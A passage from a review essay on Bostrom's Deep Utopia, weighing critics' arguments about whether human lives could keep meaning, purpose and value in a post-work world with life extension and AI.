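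They could change the result considerably. Suppose only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 77%. But that figure is based on an average, and any risk at all shortens the life expectancy of the nine in ten who don't get the treatment.

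## Do its conclusions about meaning follow?

Even if everyone got the treatment and a fair share of the wealth, they would still face the question Bostrom wrote the book about. On Clearer Thinking, he says that needs like paying the rent and brushing our teeth give our lives a shape, as an insect's exoskeleton holds its soft parts together. He wonders whether people without such needs would "just become contented pleasure blobs".

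Hammerton finds two reasons for optimism in the book. Even if life in deep redundancy had less meaning, it might contain enough pleasure, beauty and activity to make up for the loss. Or perhaps people can have meaningful lives without being useful, in which case they would lose less meaning.

### Making up for lost meaning

Bostrom told Greenberg that getting rid of suffering might be reason enough to want a solved world, but he set that aside and counted only the positive goods. He began with pleasure, which he called "intellectually uninteresting" but possibly the most important good. He then added experience texture, his term for taking pleasure in something, such as beauty, truth or goodness. In some traditional ideas of heaven, for example, souls contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result.

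Then he adds artificial purpose, with golf as his example. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, and a player could carry it there by hand, but the goal includes a rule that she must use a club. People in utopia could adopt similar rules against asking an AI to do things for them.

Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests these goods might compensate for lost meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh them against it. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a good life today scores 5 for pleasure and 5 for meaning, while a life in deep utopia scores 100 and 0. If we add the scores, the utopian life is better, by 100 to 10. If we multiply them, on the view that pleasure is worth little in a meaningless life, today's life is better, by 25 to 0. But if the utopian life scores even 1 for meaning, it is better either way, by 101 to 10 or by 100 to 25.

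Hammerton is right that Bostrom's argument has a gap, but Bostrom may not need a complete theory of value to fill it. Unless meaning takes strict priority over everything else, he mainly has to show that some meaning would remain in utopia.

Lucas Scripter, a philosopher in Hong Kong, doubts that people can always replace one source of meaning with another. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) argues that meaning builds up over a person's history and depends on their society. A translator who loses her job after 30 years might find a better hobby, but she wouldn't have spent 30 years on it. She would also be out of work in a society that still judges people by their jobs.

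Scripter limits this argument to the transition and accepts that Bostrom may be right about a world where nobody has worked for a long time. But if medicine in a solved world keeps people alive for centuries, the people who remember their careers will be around much longer than Scripter's word "transitional" suggests. They would at least have time to build a new history.

Agatonović (2025) makes a broader claim in *Humanology*, that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic tie between work and the meaning of human life. This is too strong if "work" means paid employment. McCluskey notes Bostrom's point that we don't usually pity retired people, or children who no longer have to work. The claim is more plausible if "work" includes any effort that achieves something useful, and it is then close to the main point on which Bostrom and Thaddeus Metz disagree.

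### Can a life have meaning without being useful?

According to Hammerton, Metz's theory requires people to orient themselves towards the good in a way that actually produces value. In deep redundancy they couldn't do this, because machines would produce the value anyway. Bostrom accepts that such lives would fail Metz's test. But he says people could still orient themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating what is good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than we do. He asks why that isn't enough.

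Bostrom's own theory is that meaning comes from an "encompassing transcendental purpose", which takes in much of a person's life and reaches beyond her everyday concerns. Suppose a woman arranges her life around sacred music, although machines compose and sing it better than she can. Bostrom can say that her devotion makes her life meaningful, but under Metz's theory she still lacks something crucial.

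Hammerton finds Bostrom's theory of meaning worth considering, though not groundbreaking, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Such a defense matters because a theory that permits meaning in utopia doesn't refute one that rules it out.

Some rival theories of meaning make much more trouble for Bostrom than others. Metz surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), which he revised in June 2026. Some philosophers think a life gets its meaning from its good consequences, which would leave a redundant person with very little. On Susan Wolf's influential view, meaning arises when people love things that are worth loving. That seems to suit Bostrom, but in a fuller version that Scripter quotes, Wolf adds that the person "is able to do something about it or with it". To meet that condition, Bostrom would need listening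 to music to count as doing something with it.

Bostrom's view is easiest to defend if subjectivists are right that meaning depends on what each person cares about. If you care about your golf, then golf can give your life meaning. But Metz reports a standard objection, that someone might care about keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. This would be a good artificial purpose, since it is difficult and has clear rules, yet few people would think it made his life meaningful. People therefore need a further reason to think an artificial purpose is worth pursuing.

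Metz also reports that most philosophers who believe in objective sources of meaning tie meaning to agency, so that a person has to do something to get it. Deliberating, or seeing things in a certain way, can count. A few now argue that a person can find some meaning in receiving love, or even in rest, so Bostrom's view is unusual but not eccentric.

Bostrom has shown that meaning might survive deep redundancy, but not that it would. A reader who thinks Metz's theory has a 40% chance of being right still has reason to worry, even if a different theory has more hopeful implications. But most philosophers agree that meaning comes in degrees, and a life that lacks one ingredient of it might be less meaningful rather than meaningless. If so, the compensation argument could still work.

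Metz doesn't seem to have published a reply beyond his endorsement of the book. In the encyclopedia, he lists *Deep Utopia* among works that consider meaning in particular cases, alongside others on smartphones and cinema.

O'Brien (2025), in *All Play and No Work?*, suggests that if AI can do scientific research, philosophy and art more efficiently than humans, it might be pointless for humans to do them, even though these activities seem valuable in themselves. O'Brien thinks this problem is harder to solve than the automation of work that is only a means to something else. Bostrom can offer a physicist every truth about the universe to contemplate, which would satisfy her if she wanted to understand the universe, but not if she wanted to discover something.

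### Stricter and stricter demands

Alexander organises Bostrom's suggestions by how strict a person is about cheating. Besides bliss, wireheading could give people the feeling that life is full of meaning. The remaining worry, as Alexander puts it, is that these feelings would be "objectively wrong and contemptible". Each further demand gets a different answer:

| What a person wants | What Bostrom suggests |
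|---|---|
| To feel happy and fulfilled | Wireheading |
| To take pleasure in something worthwhile | Art and scientific truths, with a mind good enough to appreciate them |
| Pleasures that don't run out | Tea and other small comforts |
| Drama and the chance of failure | Sports, games and mountains |
| To make a difference to someone | Tasks that another person wants you, in particular, to do |
| To make a difference that nobody arranged for your benefit | Religious ritual, or honouring an ancestor's wishes |

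An AI could produce new art faster than anyone could enjoy it, but over a billion years a person might still exhaust every interesting kind. Bostrom suggests that people could then adjust their standards and learn to enjoy finer distinctions. The Economist describes a more extreme case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, an immortal in a virtual world, cures his boredom by giving himself new passions, moving from mathematics and opera to table legs, by which point his appreciation is hard to tell apart from wireheading.

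Tea is a better answer because it never depended on novelty. Bostrom thinks the 162,330th cup, which a steady drinker might reach at age 200, could be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

People who want to make a difference are much harder to satisfy. Bostrom's solution, in Alexander's version, is for one person to pledge to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest. If the first person can't keep the pledge unaided, technology can make them sad. The climber can then rescue someone from sadness, and the person who made the pledge has helped by giving the climber a purpose.

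Alexander finds this gimmicky. Without the scheme, there would be no threat of sadness for the climber to prevent. The pledge helps the climber only if it is good to have a purpose of this kind, which is the point in dispute.

Bostrom admitted to Greenberg that the two-person case is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. Greenberg gave a good example of a friend who asks you to speak at her wedding. If you read out something an AI wrote, you let her down, however good the speech is. She wants your words, and she didn't invent that wish to keep you busy. Many traditions also require people to take part themselves, since robots performing a ritual wouldn't continue the tradition.

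These purposes will last only while people keep wanting things from each other. In the same interview, Bostrom says AI companions might become better friends than humans in the same ways that some humans are better friends than others. He is unsure whether our dislike of this idea is more than a generational prejudice. If the bride's closest friend is an AI, she may prefer to hear from it. Bostrom relies on human relationships for most of the natural purposes left in utopia, so he needs a firmer view of whether those relationships would survive.

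Alexander thinks ritual is the best the book can offer someone who wants to make a difference that nobody set up. For example, no robot can fast on Yom Kippur for you, and perhaps only you can carry out your grandmother's last request. He can't find anything in the book for people who want to improve many living people's lives. He consoles them by saying that most of us don't do that now and are "just sort of getting by".

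The consolation leaves out ordinary usefulness. A father who cooks dinner isn't changing society, but his children need to eat. In deep redundancy, they would eat just as well if he didn't cook.

### Would perfect knowledge spoil sport and religion?

Alexander also doubts that Bostrom can rely on sport. Weightlifting depends on biology and training, and it is exciting partly because nobody fully understands either. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after two years of training, the Olympics would be decided by who followed the training plan, and a lifter could lose the gold medal by missing one session to attend a funeral. Artificial bodies would make this worse, since the richest competitor could buy the best one and nobody would be sure what counted as an unfair advantage.

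Alexander is worried about contests whose results everybody knows in advance. Chess has remained popular since Deep Blue, and The Economist adds that e-sports (competitive video games) have become an industry even though computers can easily beat the players. This shows only that people enjoy contests a machine would win. It doesn't address Alexander's worry, because games between humans are still hard to predict.

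His argument works better for weightlifting than for sport in general. He accepts that a model might give a baseball team only a 78.6% chance of winning, which would be no worse than today's betting odds. Athletes could also refuse to look at the forecasts, as fans avoid hearing the score before they watch a recorded match. Unequal bodies need a different solution. Some sailing races use identical boats, and posthumans could perhaps compete in identical bodies, but if their minds also had to be identical, they would have little left to compete with.

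Religion has a similar problem. With enough intelligence, people might find out which religion is true. Alexander says that Bostrom's plan fails if none is, and that going to church might be like doing your taxes if one is. He also asks how people could pray with no unmet needs, or confess when they could edit out their sinfulness.

The tax comparison is unfair to religion. The heaven Bostrom mentions is full of souls who know that God exists and still love him, and a person with no needs could still give thanks. Confession is harder to preserve, because repenting of a fault you have decided to keep makes little sense. If no religion is true, people could still honour a grandmother's wishes, but few could build a whole life around doing so.

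Alexander prefers zones where utopia is suspended, which could bring back uncertainty as well as danger. Someone who regretted learning the truth about God could enter a zone that erased the knowledge and lowered their IQ to 100 so they couldn't work it out again. A weightlifter could get a random biological body in a place where nobody understood genetics or training very well.

This improves on the Everest pledge because the needs inside a zone are real. Alexander's Amish-style farmer could go hungry. A strict critic could still reply that she needs her corn only because she chose to move there. Her children wouldn't have chosen it, so their needs would be as natural as ours, but somebody would have decided to keep them from food and medicine that cost almost nothing.

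Utopians would have to argue about rules like these, and Alexander suggests that politics could be a source of meaning that Bostrom barely discusses. It may be the best addition to the list, because people who want to govern themselves can't get what they want by handing decisions to an AI, even if its advice were wiser than any voter's. But this source of meaning depends on people keeping control of their world, and Hanson doubts they could.

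### Whose values would utopia satisfy?

Hanson thinks Bostrom has written for people like Bostrom, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". People from other cultures would find less in the book about how to get what they want, since it has little on honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars. Hanson compares this with people in the USSR who wanted to find aliens because they assumed that beings so clever would be communists.

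A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that only about 5,000 stars are visible at night, so having as many descendants as visible stars should be feasible. A family that doubled in size every generation would reach that number in about 12 generations. The conqueror's wish is harder to satisfy because he wants other people to suffer, and a utopia can reasonably leave it unmet. Bostrom also allows for ancestors and ritual more than Hanson's description suggests.

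But the philosophy Bostrom draws on has a narrow base too. Metz limits his survey to analytic philosophy from the English-speaking world. He also says that the craving for eternal life, which some philosophers attribute to human nature, is much rarer among people with a Confucian, Hindu or traditional African upbringing. The desire for a purpose might vary in the same way.

Bostrom briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. McCluskey thinks this is stronger than the book's main arguments and can't see why it gets so little space. He expects that if he lived for millions of years, his own feelings about purpose would change a lot. If people can live well without wanting a purpose, Bostrom has less need of pledges and golf to provide one. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks meaning is objective, since people could stop minding that their lives lacked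 meaning without gaining any. Someone strict about cheating might also object to losing the attachment by taking a pill, even if they respected a monk who gave it up through years of practice.

Davis expects people to stop being human altogether and asks what world Bostrom is writing about. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom seems to agree with her about the future. He says it would be "a little bit of a letdown" if people in exactly their present form spent millions of years doing the same old things, and he accepts that life in a solved world might require us to give up some values. These concessions are sensible, but they make his case harder to judge, because showing that utopia could satisfy people's current desires helps less the more people change.

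Bostrom's main reply is that we may already have the values we would need. He compares these "quiet values" to stars, which are there during the day although the sun hides them. While people are in pain or danger, it is right to attend to that first. In a solved world, they could give more weight to honouring their ancestors, keeping up traditions and making their lives beautiful, which could provide the structure that practical needs provide today.

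This idea is attractive but hard to test while people still have pressing needs. The Economist suggests looking at groups who already live a little like utopians, including aristocrats, athletes, monastics and retired people. The evidence from these groups is mixed. Keynes looked at how the wealthy of his day behaved and called the outlook "very depressing". The example of monks is more encouraging, because they give up many ordinary ambitions and still find plenty of purpose. But they choose that life, and many of them believe that their prayers help other people.
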